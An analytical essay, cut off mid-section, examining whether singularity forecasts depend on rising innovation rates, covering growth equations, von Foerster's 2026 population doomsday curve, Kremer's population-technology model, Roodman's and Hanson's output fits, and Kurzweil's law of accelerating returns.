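# Do forecasts of a technological singularity depend on rising rates of innovation?

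## Four measures of innovation and what each implies

A technological singularity is a predicted period in which technology advances so fast that human affairs change beyond recognition. In some versions, a quantity such as world population or the level of technology also becomes infinite at a finite date. People have forecast a singularity on two grounds. Some extend a historical curve, arguing that technology has been speeding up for centuries and will continue to do so. Others rely on a new mechanism, usually machines that can design better machines. Any such forecast is singularitarian, whether or not its author welcomes the prospect.

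Much of the dispute over these forecasts concerns whether innovation is speeding up or slowing down. This is hard to settle because people who agree on a list of innovations can still disagree about whether the rate rose, depending on whether they use the yearly total or the number per person. The twentieth century produced more innovations than the nineteenth, but on some counts fewer per person. The physicist Jonathan Huebner (2005) reached that result in *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* by dividing a historical list of important developments by world population. By Huebner's figures, population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 6.1 billion in 2000, so the yearly number of innovations could have tripled over the century and still fallen per person.

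"Rate of innovation" can refer to at least four quantities. The absolute count is the number of innovations made in a year. Innovation per person, which Huebner calls the rate of innovation, is that count divided by population. The growth rate of technology is its yearly increase as a percentage of the level already reached. Research productivity is that growth rate divided by research effort, measured as either the number of researchers or research spending adjusted for researchers' wages.

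Suppose each innovation in a hypothetical country adds one unit to its level of technology. The country starts with 1 million people, 100 researchers and a technology level of 1,000, and makes 20 innovations a year. A century later it has 4 million people, 1,000 researchers and a technology level of 4,000, and makes 40 innovations a year.

| Measure | At the start | A century later |
|---|---|---|
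| Absolute count | 20 a year | 40 a year |
| Innovation per person | 20 a year per million people | 10 a year per million people |
| Growth rate of technology | 2% a year | 1% a year |
| Research productivity | 0.02 percentage points per researcher | 0.001 percentage points per researcher |

The absolute count has doubled, innovation per person and the growth rate have halved, and research productivity has fallen to a twentieth of its old value.

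Economists mostly work with the percentages. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) define ideas so that each new one raises productivity by a constant percentage on average. A steady flow of ideas then produces exponential (constant percentage) growth, and the number of new ideas in a year measures the growth rate. If each idea raises productivity by a tenth of a percent, the invented country went from 20 ideas a year to 10, while a historian counting inventions would have found an increase from 20 to 40. Bloom and colleagues concede that they chose this definition for convenience, and that a more accurate title would have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

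The choice of unit can determine the conclusion drawn from the same data. An essay in an OECD book discusses crop yields that rose by constant absolute amounts while research effort stayed constant. Because each increase was a smaller share of a larger harvest, the growth rate fell from 1.5% to 1.0% a year. Under Bloom and colleagues' approach, this fall is evidence that ideas are getting harder to find. Others disagree because the same effort still produced the same extra yield. The two sides agree on the yields but differ over whether adding a tonne to a large harvest is as much of an advance as adding a tonne to a small one.

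### The growth equation

What each measure implies for a forecast depends on how existing technology affects the making of more. A simple equation captures the main possibilities:

dA/dt = 0.02 A^φ

A is the level of technology, with A = 1 at the start, and dA/dt is the amount added per year. The exponent φ (phi) sets how strongly the yearly addition responds to the level. Growth starts at 2% a year for every value of φ, so the exponent affects only the growth rate after that.

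With φ = 0.5, doubling the technology level raises the yearly addition by only about 41%. The solution is A = (1 + 0.01t)², where t is in years from the start. After 100 years A is 4, the yearly addition has doubled from 0.02 to 0.04, and the growth rate has halved to 1%. These are the invented country's figures, in thousands. Its absolute count will keep rising for as long as the equation holds, even as its growth rate falls towards zero. So a rising absolute count is, on its own, very weak evidence for a singularity.

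With φ = 1, the yearly addition to A stays proportional to A, so growth stays at 2%. A reaches 7.4 after a century and quadruples every 69 years. It eventually becomes enormous, but it does not become infinite at any finite date.

With φ = 1.5, A passes every finite level before year 100. The solution is A = 1/(1 − 0.01t)², so the first quadrupling takes 50 years, the next 25, the next 12.5, and so on. The total stays below 100 years however many quadruplings are counted. The growth rate doubles to 4% by year 50 and reaches 20% in year 90. This is hyperbolic growth, in which the percentage growth rate rises with the level of A.

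A rising growth rate does not necessarily lead to infinity at a finite date. Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, and Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, both point to a case between φ = 1 and φ = 1.5 where it does not. If the right-hand side is 0.02 A(1 + ln A), where ln is the natural logarithm, the growth rate itself grows exponentially, from 2% at the start to about 15% in year 100, and A grows double exponentially. Successive quadruplings take about 43, 23, 16 and 12 years. These times shrink roughly in proportion to 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, a series whose sum grows without limit, so A never becomes infinite at a finite date. It would if the logarithm were raised to any power even slightly above one.

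Ord gives a reason why a logarithm might appear. If A is the number of AI researchers, and each contributes in proportion to log A because they benefit only weakly from one another's work, then total progress is proportional to A log A. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecast rests on growth of this kind, argued similarly and found infinite knowledge hard to reconcile with a finite world.

| Case | Level in year 50 | Level in year 90 | Level in year 100 | Growth rate in year 90 |
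|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ = 0.5 | 2.3 | 3.6 | 4 | 1.1% |
| φ = 1 (exponential) | 2.7 | 6.0 | 7.4 | 2% |
| Double exponential | 5.6 | 156 | 595 | 12% |
| φ = 1.5 (hyperbolic) | 4 | 100 | infinite | 20% |

The double exponential curve is ahead of the hyperbolic one until year 93, so someone with fifty years of data from each would probably pick the wrong one as the curve that becomes infinite at a finite date. Ord notes more generally that, without strong assumptions about the form of the equation, no finite set of measurements can show whether a quantity will later become infinite. If monthly growth rises from 10% to 20% to 30% and continues in that pattern, the level stays finite at every date, although the growth looks hyperbolic to a reader of the standard models.

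The exponent can also change over time in actual records. *On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation* (2014) relates the growth in US patent numbers to the number already reached. Growth was roughly exponential during the industrial revolution, slower than exponential in a period that included both world wars and the Great Depression, and close to hyperbolic after 1980, with an exponent of about 2.1. Forecasters in 1945 and 2010 could therefore have drawn opposite conclusions from the same series. The series is also an absolute count, which does not weight patents by how much each one adds.

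### People, scales and infinities

The equation has no term for people, which affects what one can infer from research productivity. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, Johansen and Sornette (2001) study a wider class of models in which capital and labour also help to produce knowledge. A singularity in these models requires an exponent on knowledge above one if capital and labour are constant, but can occur with an exponent below one if they grow along with knowledge.

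For example, let the yearly addition be 0.02 × L × A^0.5, where L is the number of researchers relative to the start. With L fixed at 1, this is the slow case, φ = 0.5. If the number of researchers instead rises in proportion to technology, so that L = A, the two powers combine into A^1.5 and A again reaches infinity, in year 100. By year 50 there are four times as many researchers and the growth rate has doubled to 4%, which means that research productivity has halved. Ideas get harder to find throughout. A fall in research productivity therefore refutes a forecast of hyperbolic growth only if something also keeps research effort from rising fast enough to make up for it.

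A weakness of the growth rate is that it depends on the scale used. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the standard system for rating players. But an Elo rating is in effect the logarithm of a player's strength, which determines the odds of winning, so the same programs have also improved exponentially in strength. Ord, who gives this example, finds it unclear which description is best. Whether a quantity becomes infinite at a finite date depends less on the scale. If a quantity grows without bound before some date, so does its logarithm, so a singularity appears on both scales or on neither. This doesn't hold for scales with a maximum. For example, when a machine's average time between failures becomes infinite, its reliability only reaches 100%.

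Some economists reject every exponent above one because it leads to infinity. Hakenes and Irmen, whose argument Sandberg reviews, require that knowledge neither become infinite at a finite future date nor start from zero at a finite past date. Only φ = 1 meets both requirements, since knowledge becomes infinite in year 100 with φ = 1.5 and is zero a century before the start with φ = 0.5. Sandberg replies that nobody has to believe a simple model over an infinite span of time, and this seems right. Exponential models also break down eventually, usually by flattening into an S-curve, and people still use them. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity. The claim is only that a hyperbola may fit some long stretch of growth better than an exponential does, before some limit changes the trend.

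### From von Neumann's remark to three schools

The word "singularity" entered the subject much more informally. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary of the mathematician and computing pioneer, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with him about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in how people live. These seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form.

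The remark is a single sentence among recollections of von Neumann's talk and humour, with no equation, date or data. We cannot tell which measure was supposed to be accelerating, since yearly additions to technology also accelerate with φ = 0.5. The mathematical term doesn't help much, because a function takes almost every value over and over near an essential singularity, whereas the hyperbolic curve climbs to infinity at what mathematicians call a pole. Both men knew the difference, but it would be rash to infer much from a phrase in a remembered conversation.

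Later writers have used "singularity" in many senses. Sandberg lists nine, including a shift to new forms of organisation, the point of inflexion at which progress is fastest and begins to slow, and literally infinite progress, which few if any people find plausible. Current usage is at least as loose. The claim reported in ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) presumably does not mean that any quantity has become infinite.

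Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Three Major Singularity Schools* (2007) provides a more useful sorting of views about the singularity into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong claim. The essay is on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk.

The core claim of the accelerating change school, which includes Kurzweil, is that technological change feeds on itself, so people who expect only as much change as they have seen in their own lifetimes will underestimate future change. The school's strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when new technologies, including artificial intelligence, will arrive.

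Yudkowsky associates the event horizon school with the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Its core claim is that technology will soon improve on human intelligence, the source of all progress so far, and that the resulting future will differ in kind from the past. The strong version holds that this future is absolutely unpredictable, just as no one can know where the chess computer Deep Blue will move without playing as well as Deep Blue. But a poor player who cannot name the moves can still predict who will win, which weakens the analogy. In *Singularity*, Vinge (1998) summarized the idea more mildly, writing only that progress after superhuman intelligence would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances.

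The intelligence explosion school, which includes Yudkowsky, goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. Its core claim is that intelligence produces technology, so a technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. Its strong claim is that each improvement would trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. Progress would then run at the speed of transistors rather than neurons, and intelligence would rise far beyond the human level before physical limits stopped it.

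The core claims support one another, but the strong claims contradict one another. Suppose a forecaster predicts computing power in 2099 by extending Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. This forecast contradicts the strong event horizon claim, that no such prediction is possible. It also contradicts the strong intelligence explosion claim, that smarter minds would push progress well above the old curve. Those two claims also contradict each other, because forecasting a rapid rise to the limits of physics means predicting what superhuman minds would do.

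These schools also make different assumptions about the history of innovation. Predicting when new technologies will arrive from a smooth exponential curve requires a steady growth rate, while a double exponential requires a rising one. An event horizon requires only that someone eventually builds a mind smarter than a human one, whatever the rate of innovation. Sandberg sketches a case in which human intelligence stays constant and machine intelligence rises linearly, so machines overtake people without any acceleration. An intelligence explosion does require acceleration, but only after machines begin improving their own intelligence.

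For that reason, Sandberg thinks historical data on the pace of change probably can't support or refute either the event horizon or the intelligence explosion. This is hard to dispute for the event horizon, but it may go slightly too far for the intelligence explosion, because economists can measure how quickly ideas have become harder to find, which has some bearing on whether one improvement would lead to more than one other.

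## Von Foerster's doomsday date and hyperbolic growth

World population is the best-known historical example of hyperbolic growth. In *Doomsday*, published in *Science* in 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster, with Mora and Amiot, fitted a hyperbola to it and found that the curve would reach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. The date has now passed, so we can compare the forecast with what happened.

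Biologists usually assume that crowding slows population growth. Extra animals compete for food and attract predators, so the growth rate falls as numbers rise, and the population levels off in an S-curve, as fruit fly populations do in a milk bottle. Von Foerster and colleagues suspected that people were an exception because they communicate. In game theory terms, a population that cooperates closely enough becomes a single player whose only opponent is nature, and a larger coalition may play better. If it does, the growth rate rises with the population.

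To test the idea, they collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, having discarded any that seemed to copy one another. The best-fitting curve was

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the population and t is the date in years. The estimates deviate from it by about 7%. Because the exponent is so close to one, population is almost inversely proportional to the time left before late 2026. Each doubling takes about half of the time that remains, and the growth rate is roughly one divided by the number of years left, which means about 1% a year with a century left, 10% with ten years left and 100% with one year left. Put in terms of the growth equation above, with population in place of technology, the exponent φ is about 2.

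The precision of the date was a joke. *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who points out that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and that the fit had an error of plus or minus five and a half years. The birthday is still consistent with the decimal .87, which covers several days in mid-November.

Von Foerster and his co-authors calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years from the population evidence of his time, Elizabeth I to within 110 years and Napoleon to within 30. All three would have had to assume hyperbolic growth in the first place, which makes this accuracy less impressive. The curve also does badly when extended far into the past, putting the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. The authors presented this date as entertainment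 and conceded that their assumption about communication loses some of its meaning in the remote past.

The authors made the forecast conditional on population growing as it had for two thousand years, and did not expect the number of people to become infinite. They used it to mock both sides of a debate about overpopulation. Because technology had kept pace with population for a hundred generations, they concluded that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve, as pessimists feared, but would be "squeezed to death". Their serious proposal was a control mechanism they called a "peoplo-stat", which would cut the birth rate to about half its 1960 level, or just over two children per family.

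### The forecast and the outcome

The table compares the fitted curve with the actual population in the middle of each year.

| Year | Population on the curve | Actual population | Growth rate on the curve | Actual growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 3.3 billion | 3.7 billion | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| 1980 | 4.0 billion | 4.5 billion | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| 1990 | 5.1 billion | 5.3 billion | 2.7% | 1.7% |
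| 2000 | 7.0 billion | 6.1 billion | 3.8% | 1.3% |
| 2020 | 29 billion | 7.9 billion | 16% | under 1% |
| 2026 | 480 billion | 8.3 billion | 268% | 0.8% |

For more than thirty years, the population forecast looked accurate or even too low. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that population was still ahead of schedule in 1994, about halfway to the doomsday date. The historian Alan MacEachern, in Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026), dates the first shortfall to about the same time, around 1993.

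The slowdown appeared earlier in the growth rate than in the population total. The growth rate peaked in 1963 at just over 2% a year, according to Our World in Data's *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*, and fell below the rate implied by the curve during the 1970s. For about two decades, the total still seemed to confirm a pattern of growth that had already ended, because it included all the growth of earlier years.

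Shendruk (2026) calculates in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that, under the forecast, population should have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025. Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) gives growth of 0.83% for 2026. Even if we move doomsday to 2032, the latest date the error margin allows, the curve still gives about 33 billion people today. The growth rate also implies a date, because the time left on a hyperbola of this kind is about one divided by that rate. This gave 47 years in 1963 and gives 120 now, so the implied doomsday has moved back by more years than have passed.

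Cohen says von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children. That is a little unfair, because the article recommends having fewer children, though it presents this as extraordinarily difficult and something society would have to engineer. The world has more or less met the article's target without a global peoplo-stat. MacEachern puts today's birth rate at slightly less than half that of 1960, and the Austrian Academy of Sciences' *What does the world's population look like in 2026?* puts fertility at about 2.3 births per woman.

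### Kremer's model

Von Foerster and colleagues offered a curve and a suggestive remark about coalitions, but did not explain how more people would produce faster growth. In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, the economist Kremer (1993) gave an explanation based on two assumptions.

The first is that more people means more inventors. Each person has the same chance of inventing something, and an invention costs the same to make however many people go on to use it. Technology therefore grows according to

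A' = B·L·A

where A is again the level of technology, A' is another way of writing dA/dt, L is now population and B is a constant. Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of B·L, so twice as many people produce twice the percentage growth.

The second assumption, from Thomas Malthus, is that population rises to whatever number the available technology can feed. Land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less output than the one before. Suppose output is A·L^(2/3), where A is technology and L is population, based on Kremer's "generous" estimate that land accounts for about a third of production. Output per person is then A/L^(1/3). When technology improves, people have more than they need to subsist, more of their children survive, and population grows until output per person falls back to where it started. Population therefore rises in proportion to A³, so a 1% improvement in technology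 supports about 3% more people.

Combining the two gives a population growth rate of 3B·L, three times that of technology. The yearly increase in population is that rate times L, or 3B·L², so population follows a hyperbola. Kremer's simplest model therefore reproduces von Foerster's curve almost exactly, with an exponent of 1 instead of 0.99.

Take a value of B at which a billion people improve technology by 0.2% a year:

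| Population | Growth of technology | The same, per billion people | Growth of population | Years to the next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 83 |
| 2 billion | 0.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 42 |
| 4 billion | 0.8% | 0.2% | 2.4% | 21 |
| 8 billion | 1.6% | 0.2% | 4.8% | 10 |

In the hyperbolic model, population becomes infinite 167 years after it reaches one billion. The model predicts that population will double from two billion to four in 42 years, which is close to the actual 44 years, from 1930 to 1974, by the dates in Worldometer's *World Population*. The next doubling took nearly fifty years instead of the predicted 21.

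The third column matters most for singularitarian forecasts because it never changes. In this model, each person contributes the same amount to the growth rate of technology every year, and the acceleration comes entirely from population growth. A finding that research productivity has stayed flat for centuries would therefore not be evidence against the model.

Growth can remain hyperbolic even if research productivity falls. The economist Charles Jones had objected that the equation makes technology's growth rate proportional to population, whereas after the Second World War population rose and productivity growth did not. Jones preferred A' = B·L·A^φ, with φ below one. Kremer replied by analyzing the case φ = 0, in which each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage. The population growth rate is then proportional to L^(2/3) instead of L, so growth is slower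 but still hyperbolic.

By the same algebra, if land's share is one third, growth remains hyperbolic for any φ above −2. When φ is between −2 and 0, each person adds less to technology every year, even in absolute terms, but population still heads for infinity because each small improvement brings so many new people. Innovation per person could therefore fall, as Huebner found it did, throughout a hyperbolic acceleration. Hyperbolic growth in the model still requires better technology to lead to more births.

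Kremer also considered a rival explanation, in which technological advances speed up further advances regardless of population size. In that case, productivity growth should have kept rising after the war as technology advanced, but it did not.

### Testing the model on history

The Malthusian assumption has fairly good support for the period before industrialization. *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (Ashraf and Galor, 2011) compared countries from the years 1 to 1500 and found that better land and more advanced technology went with denser populations but not with noticeably richer ones.

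Kremer's main test compares the growth rate of world population with its size since one million BC. The averages below are calculated from his population figures.

| Period | Population (millions) | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–4000 BC | 4 to 7 | 0.01% |
| 4000–2000 BC | 7 to 27 | 0.07% |
| 2000 BC–AD 1 | 27 to 170 | 0.09% |
| AD 1–1000 | 170 to 265 | 0.04% |
| 1000–1500 | 265 to 425 | 0.09% |
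| 1500–1800 | 425 to 900 | 0.25% |
| 1800–1900 | 900 to 1,625 | 0.6% |
| 1900–1960 | 1,625 to 3,019 | 1.0% |
| 1960–1990 | 3,019 to 5,333 | 1.9% |

Kremer concludes that population's growth rate was proportional to its size over most of history. This is right for the period between 1500 and the 1960s, when population rose about sevenfold and its growth rate about eightfold. It fits the earlier data much less well. From 4000 BC to AD 1500, population rose sixtyfold, but its growth rate barely changed.

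A separate test compares regions instead of using world totals. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas cut some human populations off from one another. The Old World was by far the largest of the separated regions, followed by the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. If more people make more inventions, technology and population should have grown faster in regions that started with more people, and Kremer found that they did. The population of Flinders Island, the smallest region, died out.

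This is probably the best evidence that population size matters, since nobody on Tasmania could borrow an invention from Eurasia. The same comparison would be meaningless for modern countries. Kremer remarks that Belgium is richer than the much more populous Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) because it can use technology from everywhere. Still, there are only five regions, and they differed in climate, crops and animals as well as in size. Even if the test shows that larger populations advance faster, that does not establish that growth is hyperbolic.

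### Why population growth stopped accelerating

Kremer's simplest model assumes that population adjusts instantly to technology, but people need years to have and raise children. In a fuller version that includes this delay, output begins to grow faster than population as technology speeds up, and income per person rises above subsistence. If people with higher incomes choose smaller families, population growth eventually falls, and the acceleration ends well before anything becomes infinite.

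Slate Star Codex's *1960*, a 2019 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, develops a similar idea, which he credits to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Biology limits how fast a population can grow, and in England technology may have begun to advance faster than this limit around 1650. From then on, progress made people richer as well as more numerous. On this view, total output stayed on the same hyperbola through the Industrial Revolution and until about 1960. Alexander admits that the argument depends on judging many heavily transformed graphs by eye and setting aside many outliers.

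Once more output no longer leads to more people, the feedback loop breaks. If population is constant, A' = B·L·A yields ordinary exponential growth, and if φ is below one, the growth rate falls. Davidson (2021) argues in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that the demographic transition, the shift to small families, can explain both ten thousand years of acceleration and the roughly constant growth of income per person in the leading economies over the past 150 years.

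Rising income may not fully explain smaller families. In an abstract that appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick report that the recent fall in fertility has come mainly from poor and middle-income countries, and from women with less money and schooling. They think world fertility is probably already below replacement, the level that keeps a population constant, but the Austrian Academy of Sciences still puts it slightly above.

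Few demographers expect population growth to accelerate again. Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, find that lifetime births per woman have not rebounded in places where they have fallen to low levels. The United Nations (2024) projects that the world's population will peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

Fewer children need not mean proportionally fewer ideas. According to Sandberg, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen suggested that parents now have fewer children but invest more in each, and that these better-educated people advance technology enough to make up for their smaller numbers. This could sustain growth for a while, but schooling cannot keep multiplying each person's output of ideas the way births once multiplied the number of people.

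### One hyperbola or several exponentials

Population no longer follows the hyperbolic curve, so later forecasters have also looked at economic output. Johansen and Sornette fitted both population and world output and found a singularity in 2052, give or take ten years. They knew that population growth had already peaked and took this as a sign that the transition to a new regime had begun. In a passage that Sandberg quotes, they describe singularities as idealisations that foreshadow an abrupt change, like the change in water when it boils. This is a reasonable way to use the mathematics, but it makes the forecast hard to refute, because continued acceleration and, apparently, a slowdown both count as support for it.

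*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) is the most careful attempt of this kind. It fits a model to estimates of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, going back to 10,000 BC or earlier. The model includes random shocks, so it gives a range of possible growth rates for each level of output, and that range shifts upwards as output rises. Under the fitted model, output is almost certain to explode to infinity, with 2047 as the median year. In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, Davidson gives a related figure of a 50% chance that yearly growth reaches at least 30% by 2043.

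Roodman does not expect infinite output either. Roodman concludes, more modestly, that the human trajectory looks unstable and that, if the old pattern continues, some large economic explosion is likely, most plausibly through AI. But output is the model's only variable, so growth rises with output even when higher output does not lead to a larger population, as has mostly been the case since the 1960s.

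In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson modeled much the same history, two million years of world output, as three successive periods of exponential growth. Output doubled about every 224,000 years when people lived by hunting and every 909 years under farming, and it has doubled every 6.3 years under industry. Growth became 246 times faster with farming and another 144 times faster with industry. Another speedup in that range would cut the doubling time to between 9 and 16 days.

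Hanson's forecast therefore doesn't need innovation to speed up beforehand. Sixty years without acceleration fit Roodman's curve poorly, but they are what one would expect in the middle of a mode. But two earlier jumps are very little evidence for predicting a third, and Hanson described the suggestion of a new mode within a century as weak. The industrial doubling time of 6.3 years is also odd, because it means growth of nearly 12% a year, which the world economy has never sustained. The fit allows for a gradual change from farming to industry, so growth could in principle still be rising towards that rate, but there is little sign of it.

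The farming era helps distinguish the hyperbola from the steps, because the growth rate should have risen steadily under the hyperbola but stayed flat under the steps. Kremer's figures fit the steps better. They imply that population doubled about every 930 years between 4000 BC and AD 1500, close to Hanson's 909. This isn't independent confirmation, because estimates of early output rely heavily on the same population figures.

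Ben Garfinkel argues in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that the population estimates for most of the period before about 1500 are too unreliable to distinguish smooth acceleration from a few sudden changes. Kremer's figure for the population in AD 1 is 170 million, while Worldometer uses 200 million and mentions estimates of 300 and 600 million. If 300 million is right and so is Kremer's 265 million for the year 1000, population shrank over the first millennium.

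Estimates of output are less reliable than estimates of population because they require an estimate of income as well. *Estimating World GDP* (DeLong 1998), a common source for such series, took its population figures from Kremer and had no direct measurements of world income before 1820. One of its two methods assumed a constant relationship between income and population growth and worked backwards from it. Any regular relationship between output and growth in the early part of the resulting series therefore partly reflects that assumption.

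The same problem may affect Roodman's fit. Most observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predictions, but only about a fifth should if the model has the right amount of randomness. One possible reason is that reconstructed series are smoother than real history, which was disrupted by plagues and wars.

Growth could still have been hyperbolic even if Garfinkel's objection is right, and the objection counts against Hanson's early modes as much as against Roodman's curve. The acceleration between 1500 and 1960 is much better documented, but a single step from farming to industry could explain it. So the long record supports a date such as 2047 much less strongly than the close fits suggest.

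### Turning output into researchers again

One reply accepts the historical account but disputes that the demographic break is permanent. Alexander argues that for most of history, more wealth led to more food, more people and so more researchers. Industry turned wealth into machines instead, and "tractors can't invent things". If AI systems could do research, people could again turn money into researchers by building more computers, and hyperbolic growth could resume even if each system were not much cleverer than a person. Davidson makes the same point with economic models, in which diminishing returns to research explain why growth has not risen since 1880. The same models allow growth to accelerate again if higher output leads to a larger population or a substitute for one.

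The link between technology and the number of AI researchers might be weaker than the old link between technology and population. Under Malthusian conditions with land's share at a third, population rises with the cube of technology, so growth is hyperbolic for any φ above −2. If the number of AI researchers rises only in proportion to technology, as the number of researchers did in the earlier example, growth is hyperbolic only if φ is above zero. Cheaper computers or an accumulating stock of capital would relax this condition, and both appear in the models of automated research discussed later.

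A return to hyperbolic growth also depends on whether AI replaces researchers or merely helps them. One reader told Alexander that AI would make human researchers more productive long before it did research itself. Alexander agreed but doubted that this would be enough. If one AI system doubles a scientist's progress, a second may add almost nothing, so growth would rise once and then settle. Hyperbolic growth requires that more money keep buying more research, just as more food once led to more research by supporting more people.

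## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's forecast relies on a feedback loop within technology itself. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) treats biological evolution and technological progress as one continuous process, in which each stage supplies better methods for creating the next. The rate of progress therefore rises exponentially, and so do its "returns", such as the speed or cost-effectiveness of computers. In a second loop, people devote more resources to improving a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, and Kurzweil concludes that the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially.

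Each technological method, which Kurzweil calls a paradigm, improves exponentially until its potential runs out, and then another takes over. Integrated circuits are the fifth paradigm in computing, after mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and transistors. In the essay, Kurzweil predicted that Moore's law would end by 2019 at the latest and that computing would keep improving by other means.

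Kurzweil (2005) devoted a chapter and a mathematical appendix of *The Singularity Is Near* to the law and predicted that the singularity would come in 2045. He uses "singularity" to mean a period of change so fast that it breaks with all earlier history, although growth rates stay finite.

### Twenty thousand years of progress

The essay's most famous claim is that the twenty-first century will produce roughly 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate. The figure is based on a rate of progress that doubles every decade, which Kurzweil infers from the shrinking gaps between historical milestones.

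If the rate rises continuously, the total for the century is 10/ln 2 × (2¹⁰ − 1), or about 14,800 years. To get 20,000, one has to apply the rate at the end of each decade to the whole decade. The first decade then contributes 10 × 2 years, the second 10 × 4, and so on up to 10 × 1,024 for the tenth, for a total of 20,460.

| Rate applied to each decade | Progress in the century | Time needed for 100 years of progress |
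|---|---|---|
| Opening rate | 10,230 years | 34 years |
| Continuously rising rate | 14,800 years | 30 years |
| Closing rate | 20,460 years | 25 years |

Kurzweil doesn't show his working, but the essay also says that a century of progress will take only 25 calendar years. Of these methods, only using each decade's closing rate gives that figure, since 10 × 2 + 10 × 4 + 5 × 8 = 100. This method exaggerates progress over the full century by almost 40%, but the assumed doubling time matters much more. If the rate doubled every 15 years, the century would bring only about 2,200 years of progress.

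A bigger difficulty is that Kurzweil measures a year of progress as an absolute amount. If the amount added each year has always doubled every decade, technology has grown at a steady 7% a year. An economist who measures progress in percentages would then count exactly 100 years of progress at the old rate in the twenty-first century. So the claim of 20,000 years requires only exponential growth at a constant rate. Kurzweil adds that the doubling time is itself getting shorter, which requires a rising growth rate, but he leaves this out of the calculation.

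### Where the second exponential comes from

*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to the 2005 book, derives the law for computing. It uses two quantities. V is the power of computers, in calculations per second per unit of cost, and W is the world's knowledge of how to design and build them. Better knowledge makes better computers, and better computers help people to gain knowledge:

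V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

where c₁ and c₂ are constants. Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, which is the growth equation with φ = 1. Knowledge and computing power both grow exponentially, at the constant rate c₁c₂. The two feed each other indefinitely, yet growth never speeds up in percentage terms.

Kurzweil then introduces N, the resources that people devote to computation, and assumes that they grow exponentially as well:

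N = c₃e^(c₄t)

dW/dt = c₂NV

Knowledge now grows at the rate c₁c₂N. Because N rises exponentially, so does the growth rate, and the solution is a double exponential:

W = W₀ exp((c₁c₂c₃/c₄) e^(c₄t))

All of the extra acceleration comes from resources, N. If resources double, the growth rate doubles, and if resources stop rising, growth continues at the rate it has reached. The growth rate per unit of resources stays at c₁c₂. The equation has the same form as Kremer's A' = B·L·A, with resources in place of population. In both models, the growth rate rises because the inputs rise.

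By Kurzweil's own figures, computing power per dollar doubled every three years in the 1910s and every year around 2001, so its growth rate tripled. Resources should then have tripled too, but they rose far more. The appendix puts spending on computation at about a trillion dollars a year. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus 2007) reports that manufacturers made about 780,000 calculating machines from 1911 to 1920. Even at $10,000 each in modern money, those machines would have cost less than $1 billion a year.

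Spending on machines is a crude measure of N that leaves out the clerks who did most calculations by hand. But if resources rose a thousandfold while the growth rate tripled, each dollar added several hundred times less to the growth rate by the end. Bloom and colleagues find the same pattern in the rising number of chip researchers.

A small change to the model would allow for this. If knowledge contributes W^φ instead of W, with φ below one, exponentially growing resources eventually produce only ordinary exponential growth in knowledge. For example, with φ = 0.5 and resources growing at 10% a year, knowledge growth settles at 20% a year. The double exponential therefore requires both rising resources and ideas that don't get harder to find.

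### Why Kurzweil rejects infinity

Kurzweil assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, which he calls conservative because innovations usually multiply one another's effects. For example, a faster circuit and a better algorithm each improve a computer by some factor, and together they improve it by the product of those factors.

If each addition to knowledge W multiplies the rate of progress by a constant C greater than one, then dW/dt = C^W, and knowledge becomes infinite at time 1/ln C. The appendix also covers the hyperbolic case, dW/dt = W^a, where a is greater than one.

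Kurzweil rejects these versions because matter and energy are finite and because the data, in his view, fit a double exponential. He prefers the logarithmic equation

dW/dt = W + W ln W

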